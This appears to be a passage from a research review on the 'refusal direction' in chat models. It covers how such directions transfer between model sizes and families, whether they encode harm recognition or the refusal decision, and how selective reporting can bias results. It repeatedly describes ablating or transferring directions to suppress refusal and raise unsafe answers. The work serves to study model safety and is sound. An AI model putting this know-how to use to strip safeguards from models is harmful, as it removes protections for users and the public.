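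Directions may also be convertible between models of different sizes. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer have linearly related representations. They fitted maps from smaller to larger models and found that converted vectors could still steer behaviour. In one example, a vector from Gemma 2B made Gemma 9B write about dogs. Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, makes the broadest claim, that all models share one low-dimensional refusal circuit. The proposed method reconstructs a donor's direction from concepts that both models represent, without examples of the target refusing.

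Another of Chang and colleagues' experiments supports a shared function without converting a direction from one model to another. For each jailbreak prompt, they measured how strongly one model's activation pointed along its own refusal direction, then set a second model's activation to the equivalent strength along its own refusal direction. This raised the correlation between the two models' refusal patterns from about 0.82 to about 0.90, compared with 0.98 for models from the same pretraining run. Across 12 pairings, changing this single number per prompt closed 49 percent of the gap on average. Assigning the strengths to the wrong prompts made the models less alike.

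Related models clearly share a coordinate system, so a direction from one can be applied to another without conversion. Transfer between unrelated models has less practical value because fitting a map requires running prompts through the target, and a researcher who can do that can usually extract a native direction instead. Conversion is more useful for detecting harm when labelled examples are scarce. With the same few labels from the target model, Bosco and Srinivasan's transferred detector caught 74.2 percent of requests from an unfamiliar category of harm, compared with 62.8 percent for a new detector, at the same rate of false alarms.

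### Recognising harm or deciding to refuse

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction extracted by comparing the two groups of requests could represent recognizing harm, deciding to refuse, or both. If it represents only recognition, models in the same family could share the direction without sharing any tendency to refuse.

Some evidence suggests that the refusal direction reflects recognition of harm more than the decision to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a low cosine similarity between directions derived from harmful requests and from harmless requests that were wrongly refused. The model refused both, so directions that encoded the decision should have been similar. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) looked for a direction that separates refusals from answers independently of harm, in models whose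 refusal a jailbreak had suppressed. Adding a harm direction restored refusal, though not selectively, while adding the candidate decision direction restored it for at most 7 percent of harmful requests. A classifier using the whole activation predicted the decision better than any single direction did, scoring 0.85 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The decision may therefore depend on several dimensions, but with only 70 examples the estimate is noisy.

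Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly what refusal responds to in OLMo-3. The experiment copied part of the activation from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs and measured how much refusal and moral judgement changed. Copying more of the model's representation of moral content had a growing effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction achieved. Refusal in OLMo-3 thus seems to respond to harm rather than to morality in general. But about three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation, so harm recognition is far from fully explaining it. In the other families tested, Llama's refusals responded to broader moral content, and the Qwen results were inconclusive.

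Instruction training seems to create or greatly strengthen a signal that depends on recognising harm and leads to refusal, and that is more specific than the recognition of harm inherited from the base model. The best evidence comes from the base models. OLMo-3's base model distinguished harmful from harmless requests very consistently, and its direction for doing so had settled by the end of pretraining. However, that direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the instruct model's refusal direction, far lower than expected if the two were the same. OLMo-3's moral representation, by comparison, kept a cosine of 0.757 through instruction training. Du and colleagues' base directions also failed to remove refusal from the Llama and Gemma instruct models.

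Separating the two experimentally is difficult. Chang and colleagues extracted a harm direction at the last token of each request, where earlier research had found harmfulness most clearly represented. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, this direction depended almost entirely on which token came last. Of the harmful requests used to compute it, 84 percent ended in a word, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones. The direction could largely have reflected final punctuation, so they dropped it as a comparison. Two models can therefore have very similar "harm directions" for reasons unrelated to harm.

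### Several ways to reduce refusal

A successful transfer shows that removing the donor's direction disrupts refusal in the target, but not that the target uses that direction the same way the donor does, because there may be several ways to disrupt a model's refusal.

In the final versions of three models that Coalson and Hong specially trained, four to six of the directions found during training could each make the model refuse more than 20 percent of harmless requests. Seven or eight were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Ordinary chat models probably have fewer independent refusal directions. But *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* found that a direction for a compliant persona controls whether the official Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models refuse. An edit could therefore lower refusal by changing the persona, even if the model still recognized harm.

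Some of the directions that Chang and colleagues rotated worked well despite only partly matching the target's directions, which raises the same doubt. The researchers conclude that a rotation can carry a working direction between runs, but they do not conclude that the rotated direction is the target's own direction.

Models with matching refusal directions can also have different refusal mechanisms. In Nguyen and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models, the refusal signal after supervised or preference training was strongest in the middle to late layers and then declined. After reasoning training, it grew gradually through the whole network. Two sibling models could have similar directions at one layer but build up and use the signal at different depths.

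Random controls weaken this objection for Chang and colleagues' models, where random directions had almost no effect, while siblings' directions worked as well as native ones and closely resembled them. The simplest explanation is that these siblings use nearly the same direction. The objection is stronger for transfers without a random control, including all of the developers' reports, and for RWKV-6, where the random direction alone caused more than half of the rise in unsafe answers.

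### Which results get published

Published successes, whether in research or in the developers' reports, may not be typical. Researchers can make choices that favour success, such as studying models with a clear native direction or picking the layers where two families agree best.

Selective reporting is a less convincing explanation for Chang and colleagues' sibling results, because they recorded their predictions before running the experiments and reported every target, including the rotated transfer that did not meet their criterion. Xie and colleagues also published their poor results on Llama 2.

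Chang and colleagues' models show how excluding models could make refusal look simpler than it is. In five of the 12 models used for ablation, no candidate direction passed all the standard tests for usability. The researchers kept these models by dropping the limit on side effects, and ablating each model's own direction still worked. A study that excluded them would have reported only the models with the cleanest directions, and community fine-tunes aren't guaranteed to have directions that clean.
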